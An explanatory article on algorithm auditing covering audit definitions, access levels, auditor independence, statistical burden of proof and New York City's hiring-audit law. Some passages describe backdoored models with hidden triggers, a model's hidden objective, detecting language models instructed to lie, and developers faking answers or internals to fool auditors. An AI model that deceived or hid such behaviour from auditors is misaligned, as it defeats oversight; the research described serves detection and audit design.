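# Auditing algorithmic systems: technical and social-scientific methods, and how provider access sets their scope

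## What an algorithm audit is and what access means

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of how an automated system behaves, or of what its maker claims about it, against a stated standard. The system might be a program that ranks job applicants, a search engine, a social media feed, a score that judges see before sentencing, or a large language model. Some companies audit their own systems, and others hire a firm to do it. Academics, journalists, campaign groups and regulators also carry out many audits of other organizations' systems. What auditors can learn depends on their access, which means the parts of the system they can see or use, for how long, and on what terms. The provider, the company or public body that builds or runs the system, usually decides that access.

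Almost any empirical study of an algorithm is now called an audit, as Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observed in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, but the stricter definitions conflict. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, describe auditing as repeatedly querying an algorithm from outside and inferring from the output how it works. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) instead proposes audits that require formal access and end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) makes independence part of the definition, which would seem to rule out a company's audit of itself. Most accounts agree that an audit compares a system's behaviour with a benchmark. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, define an audit as an assessment of performance against expected behaviour, and Diakopoulos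 (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a 2026 MIT Press book that refers to "core claims, expectations, or standards".

An audit's result can depend on which standard the auditor chooses. The news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported racial disparities in its false positives, the people it wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer answered that COMPAS met a different standard, calibration, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the dispute to show how auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

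An evaluation can end with a measurement of a system, while an audit compares the measurement with a standard, though both may use the same techniques. Suppose that a software vendor (the provider) sells an employer (the deployer) a program that scores each CV and passes the best ones to a recruiter. An evaluation might measure how often the program's scores agree with those of experienced recruiters. An audit might check whether the program passes women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men, a threshold from US employment regulation.

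An impact assessment starts from the more open question of who might lose out if the employer adopts the tool. Raji and colleagues note that the organisation itself usually carries it out, and that it covers trade-offs and design decisions as well as measurements. A transparency report is the vendor's own account of its product. It can supply material for an audit, but nobody outside the vendor has checked it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a company's tests or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

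### Two origins

Algorithm auditing descends partly from field experiments on discrimination. In the 1940s and 1950s, before US statutes protected civil rights, civic groups worked with researchers to measure discrimination because they had to rely on evidence and persuasion. By the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development was sponsoring large audits in which matched Black and white testers looked for homes.

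Later researchers often replaced the testers with written applications. In a correspondence test, they write equivalent CVs, randomly assign them names such as Emily or Lakisha, and count the employers' replies. Since the CVs otherwise match, a consistent gap in replies points to the name as the cause. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) explain in *Auditing Algorithms* that live testers cannot isolate race as cleanly, because any two people differ in other ways too. A name may signal class as well as race, but correspondence tests are easier to run at scale. Vecchione and colleagues cite a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four CVs each.

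Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying this design to internet platforms, and saw that the target would change. Housing auditors wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of Google's search engine examines one company. Such an audit resembles an investigation more than a survey, and the company has reason to resist it.

The other origin of algorithm audits is software testing. A tester writes down what a program should return for a given input, runs it, and looks for mismatches. Machine-learning engineers do a version of this when they score a model on examples held back from training. Auditors adopted the practices of writing a specification and running thousands of cases. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that these pre-release tests give a narrow view of a system, because data and users change afterwards and developers can tune a product to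 a known benchmark.

An early case drew on both outside observation and the inspection of rules. American Airlines launched SABRE, a flight-booking system for travel agents, in 1960. Competitors noticed that their flights were missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) counts this episode among the earliest AI audits. American's president told Congress that the airline had built the system to give its own flights preferential display. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their criteria for ranking flights, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

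### The usual methods

Sandvig and colleagues sorted platform audits into five designs: code, non-invasive user, scraping, sock-puppet and crowdsourced. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) adapted that list for regulators. The institute, a British research body, recast the non-invasive user audit as a user survey and gave programmatic interfaces an entry of their own, which makes six methods:

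- In a code audit, the auditor reads the source code, or a plain-English description of it, to learn what the designers set the system to optimise.
- For a user survey, the auditor asks people about their experience of a platform and gets a rough picture of problems that merit a closer test.
- A scraping audit relies on a script that loads pages and copies what they display, so that the auditor can count and compare content.
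- An API audit draws similar data through an application programming interface, a channel that the provider maintains for other people's programs.
- In a sock-puppet audit, programs pose as users with chosen profiles, and the auditor records what each profile receives.
- For a crowdsourced audit, real people use the platform and pass on what they see, by hand or through a browser extension.

Sandvig and colleagues doubted code audits, even though these sound the most revealing. The code of a large ranking system is not enough to predict how it will treat a particular person, because its behaviour depends on both code and data. Even after Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers argued in public over what that part did. Sandvig and colleagues thought the most promising design was the crowdsourced audit, which needs nothing from the provider.

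### Levels of access

A second set of terms describes the auditor's access to the system. With black-box access to the CV-screening tool, the auditor can submit CVs and see only whether each one passes or is rejected. If two CVs that differ only in the name are both rejected, the auditor learns little from the pair. Grey-box access adds intermediate values, in this case the scores. The auditor may then find that one CV scored 58 and the other 41, where the pass mark was 60.

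White-box access lets an auditor inspect the tool's code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and its internal activations (the values the model computes with those weights as it processes a CV). The auditor can trace which phrases moved the score, or alter the model and see what changes. Outside-the-box access covers sources beyond the tool itself, such as the past hiring decisions the vendor used to train it, the manuals, the vendor's own bias tests, and conversations with its engineers.

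Researchers dispute how far black-box access alone can support an audit's conclusions. An auditor can have outside-the-box access, such as documentation, without any of the other kinds. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who depend on a provider's goodwill sometimes receive only documentation. The deployer, rather than the provider, may hold some of the material. For example, the vendor of the CV tool may not know what pass mark the employer chose.

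*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time, and uses this division to define three access levels. The paper is only about outside tests of whether the most advanced AI models could help with things like cyberattacks, but the division fits other systems.

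| Level | Model access | Information, with examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions with fewer safeguards | Minimal: topics left out of the training data; the model's standing instructions | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds output probabilities and further training on the evaluator's own data | Substantial: how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
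| AL3 | White-box: adds a full view of internal activations | Comprehensive: a breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

The boundaries between access levels are partly convention. Charnock and colleagues classify a limited view of internal activations as grey-box access, while a simpler scheme would call any such view white-box, so readers can't tell from the label alone what access an auditor had. More of one aspect of access also can't make up for too little of another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, remains very hard to find through queries even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. Extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator who has only a few days to read it. Evaluation periods are often short. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate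 for most evaluations, and outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025.

A cap on queries can limit an audit as much as a deadline can. If the vendor of the CV tool allows 2,500 submissions, the auditor can test 1,250 matched pairs. If the tool passes one CV and rejects the other in one pair out of ten, the margin of error on the difference in pass rates is a little under two percentage points. Spreading the same pairs across twenty occupations increases the margin within each to about eight points, so the audit could miss a five-point gap in an occupation.

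The three aspects do not include the right to publish, though it determines whether anyone else learns the result. That right depends largely on who the auditor is and what agreements the auditor has signed.

### Who audits, and on whose terms

A first-party audit is done by the provider itself, a second-party audit by a contractor it hires, and a third-party audit by someone who has no contract with it. Hartmann and colleagues use the terms in roughly this way, but usage varies widely. Raji and colleagues apply "third-party" to an ostensibly independent body that a company hires to examine it, and note that the work of journalists and academics is not conventionally considered auditing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for the hired auditor and "third-party" only for one the organisation did not hire. A reader who sees "third-party audit" in a press release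 therefore still needs to find out who paid and who could edit the findings.

Auditors with deeper access are often less independent, because the provider controls access and can attach conditions to it. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which internal teams have white-box access, trusted outside firms have grey-box access, and independent researchers and users have black-box access. A contract gives the auditor access to documents, staff and unreleased products. It also brings payment and the hope of further work, and Bogen (2025) warns in *Assessing AI* that this hope can lead an auditor to soften the findings. Auditors without a contract can publish what they like, but they can usually test only the public version of a system after its release, when it may already have done harm.

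Contracts differ, however, and Bogen compares two from the hiring industry. HireVue, which sells video-interview assessments, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. HireVue published the report but made readers accept a legal agreement first, and the report did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Another hiring company, pymetrics, worked with academics who made the contract, audit protocol and budget public. Pymetrics paid their university through a research grant before they delivered results, and it could remove proprietary information but not findings. Both were second-party audits as defined here, but the pymetrics audit gave readers far more reason to trust it, though other scholars still criticised its apparent conflicts of interest.

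Regulators and courts can make access less dependent on ties to the provider, since they can compel it without becoming the provider's customer or supplier. For example, a settlement with the US Justice Department required Meta to give an outside reviewer specified information and provided for a court to resolve disputes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the leading AI companies to combine deep access with safeguards such as disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods between industry and audit jobs. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company with access close to an employee's, are another attempt to combine access with independence.

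### Harms that arise in use

Even full access to a system does not show an auditor how people use its output. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition software, it wrongly matched 28 members to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99% confidence threshold that the company recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the default, 80%. Vecchione and colleagues favor testing systems as they are actually used, and cite research on police departments that ran composite sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes through such software. The fairer threshold for the test depends on how police officers use the software, which an auditor cannot learn by querying it.

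Hiring has the same difficulty, because a correspondence test measures only the decision to call an applicant back. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 such studies in which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurred after the callback. The ethnographer Lauren Rivera observed elite firms and distinguished nine stages of hiring. Privileged applicants had an advantage throughout, partly because of interview cues that don't appear on a CV.

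The CV-screening tool could also score men and women equally while recruiters open only the first twenty files or overrule the tool for candidates they know. Interviews and observation can reveal these habits. Internal documents may record who set the pass mark and why, and a survey can reach people who abandoned the application form and so never entered the tool's data. A field experiment that follows matched applicants to the final decision measures the combined effect of software and staff. For this reason, the Ada Lovelace Institute told regulators to gather evidence on a company's policies and processes as well as on outcomes, using interviews and documents alongside technical tests.

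These methods are prone to error because people forget things and adjust their answers to sound respectable. Sandvig and colleagues cite survey research in which self-reports of behaviour were wrong up to half the time. These methods may also need permission that the provider cannot give. For example, an auditor who wants to visit the recruiters' office needs permission from the employer, not the vendor of the CV tool. Applicants can talk to an auditor without asking either company.

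## Choosing the question and the access it needs

An audit usually begins with a concern too vague to test, such as the suspicion that a CV-screening tool is unfair to women. To make it testable, the auditor specifies the harm or claim at issue, the standard, the population, the measure, and the result that would count as failure. These choices also determine how much access the audit needs, so it helps to make them before negotiating with the provider.

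### From a concern to a test

Calling a hiring tool "unfair" could mean that it rejects a larger share of women than of men, that it rejects more of the women who would have done the job well, or that it scores a CV lower when the name on it is a woman's. To compare rejection rates, the auditor needs the tool's past decisions and the applicants' sex. To check whether the tool rejects more of the capable women, the auditor would also need to know how rejected applicants would have performed, but the employer has performance records only for people it hired. To test the effect of names, the auditor has to submit invented CVs to the tool but doesn't need its past decisions.

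If the auditor chooses rejection rates, the question might be whether the tool passed women at less than 80% of the rate for men among people who applied for warehouse jobs at this employer in the first half of 2026. The harm is the loss of a chance at the job, and the population is that half-year's warehouse applicants. The measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. The standard is the four-fifths threshold, so a ratio below 0.8 counts as failure.

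Audit questions about other systems also need to be specific enough to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a claim that an image classifier stays accurate on noisy pictures. The claim specifies the kind of noise and the required accuracy, so the auditor can add that noise to test images and check whether the accuracy holds. For social media, *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes turning the audit question into scenarios, each made up of a user profile and a series of actions. To test whether a video app steers teenagers towards dieting content, an auditor might use an account registered to a 14-year-old to watch fitness clips to the end. The auditor would then count the dieting clips among the next 200 videos, having decided beforehand how many would be too many.

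Safety concerns are harder to define. Vadlamani and colleagues note that regulators have written some fairness thresholds into rules, while much safety research still relies on people recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it. The population matters here too, because an average across all of a chatbot's uses can hide a high rate of toxic replies in one of them.

A precise standard can also be a bad one. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines auditing standards for software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence. It warns that an audit can comply with a loosely designed standard, fail to achieve what the standard's creators wanted, and still lend the software credibility. Before choosing a test, an auditor should ask whether a system could pass it and still do the harm the test is meant to detect. For example, the CV tool could have an impact ratio of 0.85 for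 women overall and still reject almost every woman over 50.

### The burden of proof

When data are scarce, even a well-specified question can have two answers, depending on what the auditor presumes at the start. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test. They write the requirement as a function g of the system f, and call the system compliant if g(f) ≤ 0. For the CV tool, g(f) would be 0.8 minus the impact ratio. The auditor presumes either that the tool complies or that it does not, and abandons that presumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

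Suppose 400 women and 600 men applied, and the tool passed 120 of the women (30%) and 240 of the men (40%). The impact ratio is 0.75, but with so few applicants the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.90. Because that interval includes the 0.8 threshold, an auditor who presumes compliance would clear the tool, while one who presumes non-compliance would fail it. With ten times as many applicants and the same pass rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.71 to 0.79, and the tool would fail under either presumption.

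The presumption also affects what a provider is willing to share. Cen and Alur point out that a company has no incentive to hand over more data if it is presumed compliant, but does if it must prove its compliance. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but never state the presumption. If the presumption is compliance, a fair tool cannot meet that requirement, because a significance test can only reject a presumption, not confirm it. The rules also bar auditors from inferring an applicant's race or sex, so people who left those questions blank are left out of the figures.

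The auditor has to set a tolerance, the acceptable rate of false alarms, before seeing the results. If the tolerance is 5% for each comparison, an auditor who makes twenty independent comparisons, say across job categories and ethnic groups, has up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Drawing the boundary around a product

Suppose the vendor of the CV tool sends each CV to another company's large language model. A bad result could come from the language model, the vendor's instructions to it, the software that extracts text from PDF files, or the way recruiters read the scores. The auditor has to decide which of these to audit and find out who can give access to each.

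Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed what they call system integration audits, which look beyond a single model to how the parts of a system fit together and how it fits its surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. They place these audits at three kinds of junction, with a medical example of each:

- Between the components of one system, an auditor might check whether the transfer of patients' records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors that change its output.
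- Between a system and its surroundings, an auditor might study how physicians work a diagnostic tool's recommendations into their triage of patients.
- Between two AI systems, an auditor might assess how a commercial language model's summaries of patient records feed into a separate model that predicts risk.

For the CV tool, auditors could similarly ask whether the text extraction garbles two-column CVs, whether recruiters overrule the scores, and whether the language model's summaries leave out qualifications that a separate scoring model needs.

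The companies along such a chain hold different evidence. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that deploys someone else's model typically has the logs, the prompts and records of an AI agent's tool calls, but not the model's weights or training data. The vendor could show an auditor exactly what it sent to the language model and what came back, and still be unable to explain the answer. Only the company that runs the model could investigate further, and it may have no contract with the auditor or the employer.

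Audits seldom cover the whole chain. Of the documents Davis and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 30% dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems, and these usually assessed the upstream model and the downstream product separately. Only about a quarter discussed how outside vendors were involved. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, so the review is better evidence of how people think such audits should work than of how well they do. Its database searches ended in November 2024.

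Some auditors claim to have audited more than they tested. Davis and colleagues cite a study that set out to audit AI systems for classifying melanoma but reported only measures of the model, such as its sensitivity. A product can fail even when its model is accurate, for reasons that testing the model's answers would not reveal. For example, Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up, lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 downstream accounts.

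A narrow scope is legitimate if the auditor states it. The academics who audited pymetrics, the hiring company, examined only one of its products because they could not get access to the others. An auditor of the CV tool could likewise test the whole product from outside, record the date and the version of the language model behind it, and state that the results cannot show which part caused a failure. If the vendor later switches to another language model, the product will need a new test.

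### Is black-box access enough?

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should insist on. Cen and Alur argue that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than this to be rigorous.

Cen and Alur reach their position by asking what an auditor could prove without querying the trained model. An auditor can see from training data that a group is missing, but developers can train many models on the same data, and these may differ in accuracy and fairness. Models can also differ in these ways when they share a training procedure, or an architecture but not weights. Examining the data, procedure or architecture can still expose a questionable decision. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's feed gave an emoji reaction five times the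 weight of a like. The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, but Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An earlier audit of the formula might have made the company justify the weighting. But an auditor needs the trained model to see how the finished system behaves, and queries are the least intrusive way to examine it.

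They also see practical advantages in querying a system. The provider does not have to open up its code or data. The auditor can try situations that have not arisen yet, and can run the same test on several systems, or on one system before and after a redesign.

Casper and colleagues object that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot answering ten million requests a day would fail 10,000 times daily. Random requests are also unlikely to include the unusual string of characters that triggers a hidden fault. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, which is much more efficient than guessing. Auditors who can train the model further can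 also check whether this brings back dangerous knowledge that the developer tried to suppress.

Access to a model's internal activations can provide better evidence that a problem is absent than queries can. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If an auditor can only query the chatbot, finding no pandering in its replies is weak evidence that it never panders. An auditor with access to the activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably lacks the information it would need to pander, though a better classifier might still find it.

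Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have outside-the-box access, such as access to training data and the developer's own test results, so that they can target their tests and trace faults to their causes. To address worries about leaks, they say a provider can let auditors run white-box analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or host the auditors on site, as nuclear facilities do with international inspectors.

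The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Cen and Alur accept that auditors cannot use queries to learn a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Casper and colleagues call deeper access necessary for rigour but not sufficient. The two papers also emphasise different questions. An impact ratio is an average over many decisions, so auditors can estimate it accurately with enough ordinary queries. Testing whether any input could make a model help with a cyberattack means looking for the worst case, and a clever search is more useful for that than a large sample.

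Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should get by default. Cen and Alur think that access to the whole development pipeline is often unnecessary, and they value tests that work across many systems. Casper and colleagues fear that black-box audits will become the norm, and that weak audits will lead people to trust systems that do not deserve it.

They also differ over how far auditors can rely on a system's answers. Cen and Alur write that black-box audit results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, though they list manipulation as a concern for future work. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust the model's answers to suit them. The guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the same system the public uses, and providers have sometimes given researchers data that did not match their platforms.

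### Trading access against data and compute

Most research on this dispute had compared levels of access without varying anything else. In one such study, a team with a language model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective that a team with only query access missed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published an experiment in November 2026 that varied three resources together: how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing capacity the auditor had. They wanted to know whether an auditor who lacks one of these can make up for it with another. (Cen also co-wrote the paper that calls black-box access the minimum.)

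Their framework has seven steps:

1. Choose an audit task and the property to measure.
2. Choose a score for how well the auditor does, such as the average error of the auditor's estimates.
3. Design a probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. It takes in whatever the auditor can see and produces an estimate.
4. List the resources and pick several amounts of each.
5. Train and test a probe on every combination of those amounts.
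6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a clumsy design does not look like a shortage of resources.
7. Draw level curves, which join all the combinations that reach the same score.

An auditor can plot the number of queries against the level of access to the model's internals, then draw curves through combinations that work equally well. If the same curve includes few queries with internal access and many queries without it, the auditor can trade one resource for the other. If the curves run parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource does not help.

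Goyal and colleagues applied the framework to three tasks. In each task, the access levels start with the model's output and move inwards through its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the difference between a classifier's average outputs for two groups? | Does the answer that the developer passed on belong to the auditor's query or to some other input? | Did a language model lie when it replied? |
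| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
| Queries | From 4 up to 100 for each estimate | Between 1 and 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
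| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Score | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

AUROC measures how well a test separates two classes, here honest answers from dishonest ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect.

More queries improved estimates of the fairness gap much more than more access did. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from the smallest set of queries to the largest cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes cut it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the model's interior cut it by only 1 to 3. A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. These results support Cen and Alur's view for questions about rates.

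The number of queries an auditor needs can also depend on the kind of query. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives a mathematical example. If the auditor can only draw random samples from a population, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap the audit must resolve. If the auditor can choose the random numbers that drive a generator of test cases, the number grows only with the inverse of the gap. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.02 would take 2,500 random samples or 50 calls to the generator. This reduction requires a suitable generator and a model owner who takes part in the procedure.

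Access mattered most for detecting manipulated answers, where a dishonest developer receives one input and returns the model's response to another. Goyal and colleagues chose each substitute input to reverse the prediction while resembling the original and giving a similar level of confidence. A probe given only the predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or parameters it used, because a "yes" or "no" does not reveal which input produced it.

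Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. These gains bring the AUROC to roughly 0.69 with full access, which is far from reliable, though the average includes probes with only one query per model. More queries improved the results up to about 100 per model.

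The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a side test, Goyal and colleagues substituted the nearest input with the opposite prediction, without matching its confidence. An auditor could then detect the manipulation almost perfectly from the raw score alone, because the substitutes' scores were unusually close to the model's cut-off. A more careful developer might also fake the internal values, which the experiment did not test. The researchers expect this to be harder than faking a prediction, but say that detecting it would take a sophisticated probe and checks across many samples.

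An auditor may be able to detect manipulation without access to the model's internals. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) agree that an auditor with only one source of answers cannot detect it. They propose comparing the provider's official audit interface with an independent source that the auditor trusts. The two need not match exactly, because the auditor can estimate the expected differences and look for discrepancies beyond them.

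To test lie detection in the language models, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which a user asked whether a statement was true. In some, the model had been instructed to deceive. Giving the probes access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised their AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, the probes averaged 0.90. With one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035.

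These averages hide large differences between models. With only the text of the reply, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A regulator who set an access requirement after testing only Gemma might set it too low for Mistral.

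The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all the transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and changing the model's usual answer for such a user. On these changed answers, the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, which is about chance. More transcripts often made the results on new lies slightly worse, and more access did the same for some kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor who reports a lie detector's accuracy should say which kinds of lies the detector was tested on.

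Two of the experiment's three tasks used simulated classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers, far simpler than most commercial systems. The third used real language models but only benchmark transcripts. Better audit methods might do more with the same resources, so the scores are lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve. But some scores may be too high, because the fairness figures come from the best of 64 runs, which the researchers selected using the test data.

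The query counts don't include the work of training the fairness probes. The researchers trained them on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they already knew, a collection that an auditor of a single commercial product doesn't have. The experiment also didn't include access to weights, training data or documents, which make up much of what Casper and colleagues ask for. It is better evidence for matching an access request to the audit question than for preferring one level of access in general.

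### The least access for each kind of question

The table gives the lowest level of access that can produce a useful answer. More access may make the answer easier to get or more certain.

| Question | Least access | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do two groups get different results on average? | Black-box, with many queries and a realistic sample of inputs; or a full record of past decisions | The sample may not resemble the real applicants |
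| Does changing a name change the result? | Black-box, with invented inputs | Pass-or-fail outputs hide small effects, so the auditor needs many pairs or the scores |
| Does accuracy hold up under a stated kind of noise? | Black-box, with labelled test cases | The result covers only that kind of noise |
| Can the system fail in a given way? | Black-box, if the auditor finds an example | Finding no example proves little |
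| Is a rare or hidden failure unlikely to exist? | White-box | Even a thorough search gives evidence, not a guarantee |
| Could further training bring out a dangerous ability? | Permission to train the model further, directly or through an interface | A short or poorly designed attempt may miss the ability |
| Are the provider's answers genuine? | Black-box plus an independent source; without one, raw scores and hidden layers | A careful provider may also fake internal values |
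| Is a language model lying? | Reply text and many labelled examples for a rough answer; one hidden layer for a better one | Detectors may fail on new kinds of lies |
| Did the developer use unsuitable or unlawful training data? | Outside-the-box: the data and records of where they came from | The data alone do not show how the model behaves |
| What did the developer know, and why did it choose this design? | Outside-the-box: documents and staff | Records may be incomplete and memories faulty |
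| Which part of a combined product caused a failure? | The deployer's logs and prompts, and separate tests of each part | The company behind the underlying model may refuse to help |
| What happens once people act on the output? | The deployer's records, and interviews or observation | Access to the model does not answer this question |

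## What laws and contracts let an auditor see

An auditor who knows what access a question requires still needs a right to it. A law may oblige a company to open its records, or a contract may list what the company will share. Without either, the auditor can use only publicly available information. The people who draft the law or contract therefore decide much of the audit's scope before it begins. Under New York City's hiring law, for example, the auditor needs an employer's selection figures but has no right to the vendor's model.

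### What New York City's hiring law measures

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test each tool every year. They must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

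Suppose the CV-screening tool passed 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women. The rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. If three more women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8. To estimate how much chance could have affected the ratio, the auditor takes its logarithm, which has a standard error of √(1/45 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200), or about 0.17. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 1.05. The data are therefore consistent with a tool that passes women at little more than half the rate for men, or at the same rate.

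The city's rules do not require such an interval, but they require the summary to state how many applicants were in each group, so a reader can calculate one. The rules also set no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though the figure may help someone suing it under federal discrimination law.

The required calculation leaves out age and disability, and it does not test whether high scorers do the job well. Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, found that published audits left out 20% of their impact ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups.

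The law's duties fall on employers, because the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. Yet an employer and its auditor usually cannot see the vendor's training data or how its software works. The employer also decides whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same CV tool with the same pass mark, and only one would need an audit.

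### How employers and the city applied it

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for the required documents in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 had published both. The sample was weighted towards companies that recruit Cornell graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

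These numbers do not show what share of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

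Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that many tools on the market fall below that mark, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published disparity could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. This pattern is what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, but the researchers could not prove that they were.

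The audits are hard to find because the city keeps no central register. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe extensive difficulties in assembling the 116 audits they knew of by early November 2024.

In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls to the city's complaints line; 75% of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the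 employer.

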